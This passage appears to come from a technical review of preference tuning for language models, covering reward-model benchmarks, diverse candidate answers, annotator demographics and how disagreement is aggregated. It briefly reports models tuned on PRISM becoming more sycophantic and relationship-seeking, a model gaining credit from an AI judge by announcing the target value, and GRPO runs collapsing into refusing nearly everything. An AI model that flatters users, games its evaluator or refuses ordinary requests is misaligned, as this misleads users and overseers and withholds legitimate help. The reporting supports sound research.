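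For a single article, some loss of variety is harmless or even welcome, since 16 accurate summaries should be similar. Using the same template for unrelated articles is harder to justify, and measuring variety one article at a time doesn't detect it. GRPO was the best compromise in this experiment. It kept more than three times as much variety as SFT or DPO on the synthetic data and scored only about 3 points lower than SFT on news.

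On the safety test, synthetic pairs raised Llama's KTO score on violence to 95.5%. For this task, the larger model was instructed to decline harmful requests firmly and offer something useful instead. The moderation service checks only for harmful content, so the score doesn't show whether the answers were useful.

### Losses on tasks outside the preference data

Preference tuning can also cost a model abilities that no annotator was judging. Researchers call this the alignment tax. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes an early remedy, which is to keep training on ordinary pretraining text during preference tuning. In symbols, the developer adds

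$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

to the objective, where γ sets how much the old task counts. The KL penalty acts only on the prompts used in tuning, so it doesn't directly protect behaviour on anything else. The added term does, at least for the kinds of text it includes, and the survey reports that it reduced the tax substantially.

The survey also notes that preference tuning can harm a model's calibration, which accuracy scores can miss. A pretrained model is often well calibrated, meaning that answers it considers 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. Preference tuning can disrupt this match by shifting probability toward the most likely answers.

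Which method loses the least performance in a new domain depends on the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on familiar and unfamiliar data, using an AI judge checked against human judgments. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO did best on safety, and PPO best balanced concision with volunteering useful information. Someone who had ranked the methods on news summaries would not have predicted these results.

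### The same subject, a different request

A reward model can also fail on a familiar subject when the user wants an unusual kind of answer. A legal definition of armed robbery should be terse and formal for a lawyer but conversational for a class of teenagers. A reward model that has learned a single average preference will score the same answer highest for both.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark around this problem. They took 1,097 English prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each, in styles that clearly differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model was then given all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best choice. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

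Under this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the answers in the same order scores exactly at chance, however well it judges general quality. Each pair of answers appears with both of its prompts, and the correct ranking reverses from one prompt to the other, so the model gets half of the pairs right. It picks the best of four answers a quarter of the time.

Of the 24 reward models and AI judges that Zhou and Li tested, the best got 69.97% of pairs right. Some arithmetic shows what that means. Let $R$ be the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly for both prompts, and $W$ the share it ranks wrongly for both. Its accuracy is then

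$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - W)$$

An accuracy of 70% requires $R$ to exceed $W$ by 40 points, so the best reward model switched its preference correctly on between 40% and 70% of the pairs. On the rest, it either preferred the same answer for both prompts or got both prompts wrong. Choosing the best of four answers was harder, and no model did so more than 49.27% of the time.

Accuracy depended on the type of reward model. Of two versions of the open model Tulu 3 with the same starting point, the one with a separately trained reward score got 62.7% of pairs right. The implicit reward of the other, which was tuned with DPO, got 55.4%, not far above a model that ignores the request. Qwen3-235B has about thirty times as many parameters as the best reward model, but it did almost exactly as well when asked to rank all four answers. It was also less consistent, giving the same ranking for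 all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller model. A reward that changes with the phrasing of a request adds noise to training, even if its average accuracy is good.

The best reward model did worst on reasoning prompts, where it judged 65.9% of pairs correctly, compared with about 73% for chat and safety. Zhou and Li kept only correct solutions and varied only their style, so this score doesn't measure the model's mathematical ability. They suggest that derivations and code leave less room for style, which makes the answers harder to tell apart.

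Real requests may be even harder. The models that wrote the prompts were given the answers and could specify what made one of them suitable, whereas a person who wants a short, informal explanation often just asks the question. Zhou and Li also didn't tune any language model with these reward models, so it is unknown how many of the wrong rankings would lead to unsuitable answers.

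## The candidate answers that annotators choose between

Each prompt in Zhou and Li's benchmark comes with four answers that clearly differ in style. In ordinary preference data, the candidates usually come from chat models that answer the same prompt independently, so the answers may be alike and leave annotators little to choose between.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, illustrate the problem with a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. If all the candidates are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the label reflects a preference for its tone or length. Recruiting more religious annotators only adds more labels of the same kind.

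Suppose a model gives a religious reply to such prompts 4% of the time. The chance that four independent samples include at least one religious reply is $1-0.96^4$, or about 15%. So on about 150 of 1,000 prompts, annotators can show whether they want a religious reply. On the other 850, whoever the annotators are, all the candidates are secular, so religion cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

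A few answer pairs can be enough to teach a reward model a preference if the answers differ in one clear way and the same kind of answer is consistently preferred. For example, a handful of bold-text pairs biased a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. But a religious and a secular reply usually differ in other ways too, and annotators disagree about which is better.

### What people chose and what models wrote

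Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with models' usual answers along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress diversity, participation and personal freedom.

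The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", each with four short answers generated by Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers picked the other three by hand to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

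Choosing a secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The self-expression and survival answers were scored the same way. In every country, people's scores spread widely on both sides of 0.5. Scores were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political, so annotators from more countries might have added little variety on these two dimensions.

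The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The pattern was similar but less consistent in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as matched if their score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. The other 59% of people leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did.

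This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each person's score is based on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned these dimensions, or about 7 per dimension if they were split equally. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on each dimension averages about three choices. If people picked among the three curated answers at random, 63% would average at least 0.5 on a given dimension and about 40% would do so on both. The cut-offs were probably close to 0.5, since nearly all the model scores were above it. A population with no consistent values could therefore have produced a similar figure. Evidence of real differences between people would be each person leaning the same way on different prompts.

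Annotators often chose the default answer, which was the model's usual kind of response. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if people chose at random. There was good reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression and so gave those values two of the four answers. But excluding them removed most of the choices made in three of the five countries. Including them shifted scores towards self-expression, although a sizeable group in each country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

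### Asking for answers that differ

Most preference datasets get their variety from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Zhang and colleagues report that even at a temperature of 1, 60–80% of sets of four samples from a model included no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one, though their averages across models were 85% without a traditional answer and 70% without a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not reliably help, since more random wording need not change the values an answer expresses.

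One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!", most went on to ask what was on the user's mind, and none questioned whether chatting was a good idea.

The researchers instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They do this with a single prompt that asks a model to write four responses at once, representing diverse values. The model has its earlier answers in its context as it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them. With this prompt, GPT-4o offered to chat in one answer, proposed talking through the task in another, and suggested spending just five minutes on it in a third. The prompt doesn't mention the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a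 survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

Negative correlation can't explain all of this increase. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt, then at most 16% of sets can contain one, even when no set has more than one. For 60% of sets to contain one, at least 15% of all answers must be traditional. The instruction must therefore also make unusual answers more common.

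The change doesn't always produce varied answers, either. When asked in the same way about procrastination, Qwen2.5-72B wrote four answers that all welcomed the break. After the change, 40% of answer sets still had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

### Training on three sets of candidates

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidates change what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and paired them with three sets of candidates:

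- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B
- PRISM's original answers, sampled independently from 21 models
- sets of four varied answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together

GPT-4o replaced the human annotators. In each run, it chose the candidate that best fitted one target, such as traditional values. If several candidates tied for best, the choice among them was arbitrary, so sets of similar answers produced mostly noise.

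The researchers then steered two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest was to put ten prompts and their chosen answers in the model's instructions. The other three were SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. The score is how often GPT-4o judged that the steered model expressed the target value more than the original model did, so 50% means no change. The table shows the DPO runs, with the smaller model first.

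| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, varied sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the change across all the fine-tuning methods as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. Of the 24 fine-tuned runs on varied sets, 16 fell in that range and seven were lower. Five of those seven targeted secular-rational values, which the original models already favoured. Varied answers from one model beat independent answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival-oriented answers in its instructions, which scored 43% with varied sets and 49% with PRISM's original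 sets.

"Near chance" slightly understates the results from the independent samples. With PRISM's original answers, every fine-tuned run that targeted survival values won between 60% and 65% of comparisons.

The GRPO runs are harder to compare than the DPO runs because their KL penalties differed. With independently sampled candidates, GRPO tended to collapse into refusals, and at low penalties some models answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers usually prevented this with a stronger penalty, which also keeps the win rate closer to 50%. But varied sets also did better when the penalty was the same. When the smaller model learned traditional values at β = 0.1, it scored 83% with varied sets and 51% with independent samples from the same Llama model.

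GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, which further complicates their interpretation. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Using the same judge for both strengthens the negative finding, because models trained on independent samples did poorly even when tested against the standard used to label the data, so errors in that standard can't explain the failure.

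Using GPT-4o as the judge weakens the positive finding, because a model can learn to please the judge without changing much of substance. After SFT on varied sets for secular-rational values, the smaller model began its answer to whether organic food is healthier with "From a scientific perspective". GPT-4o was instructed to judge which answer exhibits more of the target value, so a model could earn credit by announcing the value. When Meta collected Community Alignment, it instructed the model writing the candidate answers not to use openings of this kind.

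The targets were also simpler than people's preferences. Every label in a run favoured the same end of one dimension, but a person might want a religious reply about grief and a secular one about history. The test shows that varied candidates make a model easier to steer in a chosen direction, but not that one model can satisfy people who want opposite things, or that its answers become more accurate or useful. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result "comparatively weaker" than the negative one because they tested no values beyond these two dimensions.

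### Do different models write the same answer?

The 21 models did little better than one, which suggests that their answers overlap heavily. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found such overlap in answers to open-ended requests generally. It asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, and reported two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across many prompts, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

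Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They rejected the claim that the answers form two clusters but confirmed that they are concentrated. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Rivers reached 90% in a set of answers from the original study. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

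Their stronger criticism is that answers can score as alike in *Artificial Hivemind* simply because they respond to the same prompt. The paper counts two answers as alike if their numerical representations have a similarity above 0.8, and it compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also passed the threshold. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Judging how much of the rest is unusual would require human answers to the same prompts.

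The Community Alignment survey avoids the first problem because it classifies answers by the values they express. It still has the second problem, because participants chose from prepared answers while the models wrote freely. The survey therefore doesn't show how varied people's own answers would have been.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. This result supports the idea behind negatively correlated sampling, as does the earlier finding that asking for several answers with their probabilities makes creative writing more varied.

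### Training on people's own choices

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a later study of whose preferences to collect, cites Community Alignment to support the argument for varied candidates. Results from models trained on people's own labels are more mixed.

PRISM's candidate answers may vary little on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, but they evidently differ enough in other ways for a model to learn from annotators' choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons, people consistently preferred models tuned on PRISM data. The tuning also amplified sycophancy and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

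In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on three datasets, including the English part of Community Alignment. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each DPO model with an SFT model trained on the same dataset.

| Preference data | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69% | 72% |
| PRISM | 51% | 65% |
| Community Alignment | 36% | 71% |

On Community Alignment, DPO improved Llama's answers and made Pythia's worse. Imai and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that lets β vary between comparisons, to allow for stronger and weaker preferences. It raised Pythia's win rate to 41% or 48%, depending on the assumed distribution, but both are still below the SFT model's level. Varied candidates therefore don't guarantee better answers, although the datasets differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the candidates, and an AI judge that applies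 one set of preferences may undervalue what a varied group of people wanted.

A more direct question is whether annotators used the extra choice to express personal tastes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for them in the choices of 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They gave each person $u$ a separate reward,

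$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is an existing reward model's numerical representation of an answer, $V$ holds a few possible directions of preference, $\bar{w}$ gives the weights that everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ is one person's departure from them. The shared weights predicted new choices about 3 points better than the original reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Removing every personal term changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same for annotators with more than 200 pairs, and PRISM showed no reliable benefit either.

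To check that the method could detect personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known, conflicting preferences. Each user's own fitted reward predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's did. The method would probably also have detected strong, consistent differences between real annotators, but it might have missed weaker ones and would have missed any that the reward model's representation leaves out. The result is what one would expect if much of the spread in Meta's survey came from people preferring different things on different prompts.

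Varied candidates may have made annotators less likely to choose flattering answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that shares some authors with Community Alignment, measured how often annotators chose the more agreeable answer, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, LMArena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

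Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative annotators and varied candidates may both reduce the reward for flattery, but note that annotators had different roles across the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate either cause. Ties explain part of the small gap. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF and 52% in LMArena's votes. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in the other two datasets. In its instruction, Meta asked for diverse values and didn't mention agreeableness, so on most pairs its annotators couldn't choose a less flattering answer.

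## How annotators' backgrounds change their ratings and the trained model

Varied candidate answers matter most if people want different things, and developers often recruit annotators from many backgrounds because they assume this is the case. Two questions are easy to confuse: whether groups rate the same answers differently, and whether models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently.

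Groups of annotators can rate answers differently without changing the trained model. Suppose women rate the toxicity of two answers to the same prompt as 4 and 2 out of 5, while men rate them as 3 and 1. Both groups find the first answer more toxic, and preference tuning learns only from such comparisons. A group's ratings change the model only if its members rank some answers in a different order, or give equal ratings to answers that other people rate differently.

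### Individuals, topics and groups in PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate up to four short answers to each of their opening prompts. In 40 cases, different people sent the same prompt and received the same answer. The highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. Three people wrote "Hello" to a Claude model, received the same reply, and rated it 1, 24 and 100. When one person received the same answer from two models, the scores differed by only 6 points on average, and by 1 point or less half the time.

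The contrast between 6 and 35 points exaggerates how much people's preferences differ. People who received two identical answers saw them side by side, so the 6 points mostly measure how precisely they can place a slider, not whether they would give the same score on another day. Some of the 35 points may also come from people using the slider differently. That would fit with Eldagla and colleagues' result, which did not find reliable personal tastes in PRISM.

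Average scores differed very little between demographic groups, but participants' backgrounds had a clearer effect on what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how each demographic trait changed the chance of raising each topic. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. In 84% of the 273 clusters of nearly identical prompts, the participants were at least as mixed as a random sample.

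Topic also affected which of the 21 models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when participants could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings also varied with participants' location. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

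These regional shifts are weak evidence of regional tastes. Participants in different regions may have asked about different things, and small samples produce unstable rankings. In a random sample of 100 participants, only about 13 people rated any given pair of models, and almost any of the top ten models could rank first. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a participant's group is less informative about scores than the individual person or the topic, although they did not neatly divide the variation in scores among the three.

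Participants also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely. Factual accuracy, good writing and helpfulness each averaged between 87 and 89, with much less disagreement.

### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether the choice of annotators matters to everyone else. They drew a group of people from PRISM's US sample, found the model that group rated highest, and calculated how the whole sample rated that model. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over.

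Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample rated poorly. Groups of men also tended to pick models that were worse for the whole sample than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of White participants picked models with a slightly higher average rating across the whole sample than representative groups did, but those models were worse for non-White participants.

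No model suited most people. Participants chose the most popular one only 45% of the time when it appeared beside other models, though picking at random among four would have given about 25%.

The simulation involves choosing among models that were already trained, so it can't show what training on each group's preferences would do. Kirk and colleagues call such training the ideal experiment but did not attempt it. The groups also had different conversations, so men may have picked a different model because they asked about different things.

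### The same answers, rated by different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided the second problem by drawing everyone's material from one pool, and then trained models on the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany. An open 7-billion-parameter model without safety training answered prompts about gender, sometimes with an instruction to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant saw five prompt-answer pairs, chosen at random from the pool of 1,761, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 5,475 ratings on each dimension.

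The researchers report that men had 18% lower odds than women of rating an answer as toxic. If half of women rated an answer as toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating an answer as emotionally aware, so if half of White participants gave that rating, about 59% of Black participants would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as emotionally aware, so if half of liberals did, about 56% of conservatives would.

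These differences are modest but probably not due to chance. The analysis estimated 70 effects of background across the five dimensions, and seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any dimension, although the prompts were all about gender and the German participants read machine translations.

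Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore does little to predict how she will rate a particular answer.

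### Models trained on one group's ratings

For each comparison of two annotator groups, Ali and colleagues took an equal number of ratings from each group and used DPO to train one version of a model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

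In the table, the ceiling on the number of ratings is the smaller group's headcount multiplied by five.

| Groups compared | Dimension | Most ratings available per group | First group's model minus second group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 2,550 | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 1,040 | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 690 | +0.046 |

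All three differences were statistically significant. The last two mean that about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware.

Relative to the overall effect of training, these differences were larger for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between training on women's and on men's ratings was about a seventh of that. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic differences were each more than half of that.

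The differences might not be the same with other annotators. All seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, and the two groups in each comparison rated partly different answers, because each person saw only five. If the women happened to see more useful examples than the men, all seven models would show it, so agreement between the models can only rule out a quirk of one model. A good control would be to train models on two random halves of the women's ratings and measure how much they differ.

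One test can serve as a rough check on the training itself. Every model answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions, which have nothing to do with emotional awareness. The scores of the versions trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by up to 2.9 percentage points for individual models, in either direction, but the average difference across the seven models was only 0.2 points. Differences of a few points can evidently arise by chance in a single model, but averaging over seven removes most of them.

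Black and conservative participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Leniency alone can't explain this, because a group that rated every answer one point higher would still prefer the same answers. These participants may have distinguished less sharply between good and bad answers, or preferred different answers.

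The results show that the choice of annotators changed the models, but not which model each group would prefer, because the scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's own standard. Two experts checked its scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, but Black and conservative participants didn't rate the models trained on their groups' preferences. They might have found those models' answers more emotionally aware.

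Differences between annotator groups seemed to affect the trained models only on the dimension that the annotators rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on the other groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ in toxicity. However, the comparison of DPO with GRPO shows that the two dimensions were still connected in training.

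| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional-awareness ratings | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training on either kind of rating improved both scores, and adding emotional-awareness ratings made DPO less effective at reducing toxicity. If a general improvement carries over from one dimension to the other, differences between annotator groups might too, but the effect could be too small for this experiment to detect.

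GRPO did poorly for Ali and colleagues, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that it did much better than offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues had a reward model that could score any new answer. Ali and colleagues converted human ratings directly into rewards, and people had rated only the collected answers, so GRPO may have had little useful feedback on new ones. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about this set-up than about the two methods in general.

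### Several ratings of one answer

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement, using everyone's toxicity ratings. They did not match the amount of data across the five methods, as they had across demographic groups. The figure for full consensus is an estimate based on their finding that raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers.

| Method | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity |
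|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, and an average also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3.

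A simpler explanation for why majority vote did hardly better than choosing one rater at random is that it works badly with few raters and many options. Answers had about three raters each, and some had only two. If two raters disagree, or three all give different ratings, the vote is tied and the procedure picks one of their ratings at random. With ratings of 2, 4 and 5, majority vote could return any of the three, while the average rounds to 4. Three raters who used all five options equally often and independently would all give different ratings 48% of the time.

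Averaging and majority vote started with the same number of labels, so the amount of data can't explain the gap between them. Full consensus may well have failed because it had only about a twentieth as much data as the first method. A test of whether a model learns less from unanimous answers would need to use the same number of labels for each method.

Training on the original five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the ratings were merged into three categories and 0.198 when they were reduced to "agree" or "disagree". This comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. The two-point version had less data as well as less detail, because Ali and colleagues discarded neutral ratings to make it. A coarser scale also turns some preferences into ties, since one person's ratings of 4 and 5 for two answers both become "agree".

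The difference between the five-point and two-point scales was statistically significant. The difference between the five-point and three-point scales was less than half as large, and the paper calls it marginal, but reports almost the same p-value, 0.014. One of these figures is probably a misprint. None of the participants used the shorter scales, and people might rate differently if they had only two options.

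All these reductions started from a high level of toxicity, because the researchers chose models whose makers had left out or removed safety training. Toxicity would fall less in a model that rarely writes anything toxic.

### Whose opinions reward models match

A developer who uses an existing reward model also inherits preferences from annotators someone else hired. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups. It mainly used OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups.

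Each reward model scored every answer option as if it were a chatbot's reply. Elle converted the scores into percentages by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum, then measured how far these percentages were from a group's answers. For a question with $N$ options in a natural order, such as "a lot" to "not at all", the match is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that the reward model's percentages would have to move to reproduce the group's. A perfect match scores 1.

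The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On questions built from PRISM, for which Elle used another measure of distance, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the reward models ranked the groups similarly. In the survey data, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, and 0.91 for income groups. The reward models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with strong political ideologies and some religious groups tended to rank low.

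This ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A reward model that scores all four equally gets a match of 0.83, while one that gives all its weight to the group's favourite option gets 0.67. Reward models with similar scores for every option will therefore look closer to divided groups than to groups that mostly agree, whatever opinions they learned from annotators. The seven reward models also had different starting models and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether particular annotators caused a match. Prompting the reward models to favour a target group did not remove their biases.

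Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, come closer to connecting annotators with reward models, because they trained their own on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same small model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out a different fifth of the data in a repeating pattern, so that every comparison was in the training data 20 times and missing five times. They always left out a person's comparisons together. For each comparison, they then calculated

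$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{seen in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not seen})$$

If the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 when the comparison is in its training data and 0.4 when it isn't, the difference is 0.5. A large difference suggests that the model memorised this choice instead of learning a rule that covers it.

In PRISM, the best predictor of these results, apart from how strongly the person had preferred one answer, was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to recognise the styles of popular models and favoured them in new comparisons, but had to memorise the cases in which a less popular model won. Participants' traits were only modestly informative, which agrees with the small group differences that Kirk and colleagues found. A reward model trained on ratings from 1,500 varied people may therefore still learn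 mostly about differences between the 21 chatbots they rated.

Traits mattered more in Community Alignment, mainly because of annotators with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted their choices much less accurately when those particular annotators were absent from the training data, even though it still included others with the same level of education. Having some members of a group in the training data was therefore not enough to predict the choices of the rest.

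Nearly all of the less educated annotators joined in a second round of recruitment, which Meta had designed to reach them. The data therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment round, and the result doesn't show that less educated people want different answers. These annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models picked up traces of the recruitment round. The estimates for left-out comparisons are also rough, because each comparison had only five runs.

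### The missing test of a broader pool

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a broader pool of annotators makes a chat model better for groups outside the pool, or on new tasks. Such a test would keep the prompts, candidate answers and number of labels fixed, and change only who gives the labels. People from groups that supplied no labels would then judge the tuned models. Ali and colleagues changed the annotators but used an AI judge, and each of their group comparisons was between two narrow pools. Verhoeven and colleagues left out individual people and recommend that future tests leave out whole groups.

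The result would be relevant to only some of the reasons for wanting a diverse pool of annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that researchers have rarely explained why diversity matters. Diversity doesn't matter if annotators only apply a developer's standards on its behalf, but if they have the authority to decide how a model should behave, representing the population is a matter of fairness, even if it doesn't improve test scores.

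Two studies from outside chat models come close to parts of the missing experiment. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found wide differences between demographic groups' judgements of fairness in content moderation. It trained a separate classifier on each group's labels and tested it on other groups' labels and on the combined labels. This design measures transfer between groups, but the classifiers only predict judgements and don't write answers.

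*PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Performance fell with most of the reward models tested, and fell most with one that used a single network to fit all the annotators' conflicting standards. Performance barely changed with the paper's own method, which sends comparisons to different specialised parts of the reward model. Broader pools of annotators may therefore need a different kind of reward model. But the benchmark consisted of simulated movement tasks, and the scores measured how well the resulting systems moved, not whether people outside the pool preferred their behaviour.

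## How disagreement between annotators is combined

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is asking. Training merges all the annotators' preferences into that score, so a developer can recruit a much broader pool of annotators and still end up with nearly the same model.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the shorter of two answers and 40% always choose the longer. The pooled labels favour short answers 60:40, so the reward gap is 0.405, as in the earlier example of a closing offer. If both lengths were equally common before tuning, a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives short answers 98% of the time. It does this for every user, because it has no information about who prefers which length.

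Suppose this pool replaced a narrower one in which only 20% of annotators wanted long answers. The developer has doubled the minority's share of the labels to 40%, but the model still gives long answers only 2% of the time, up from almost never.

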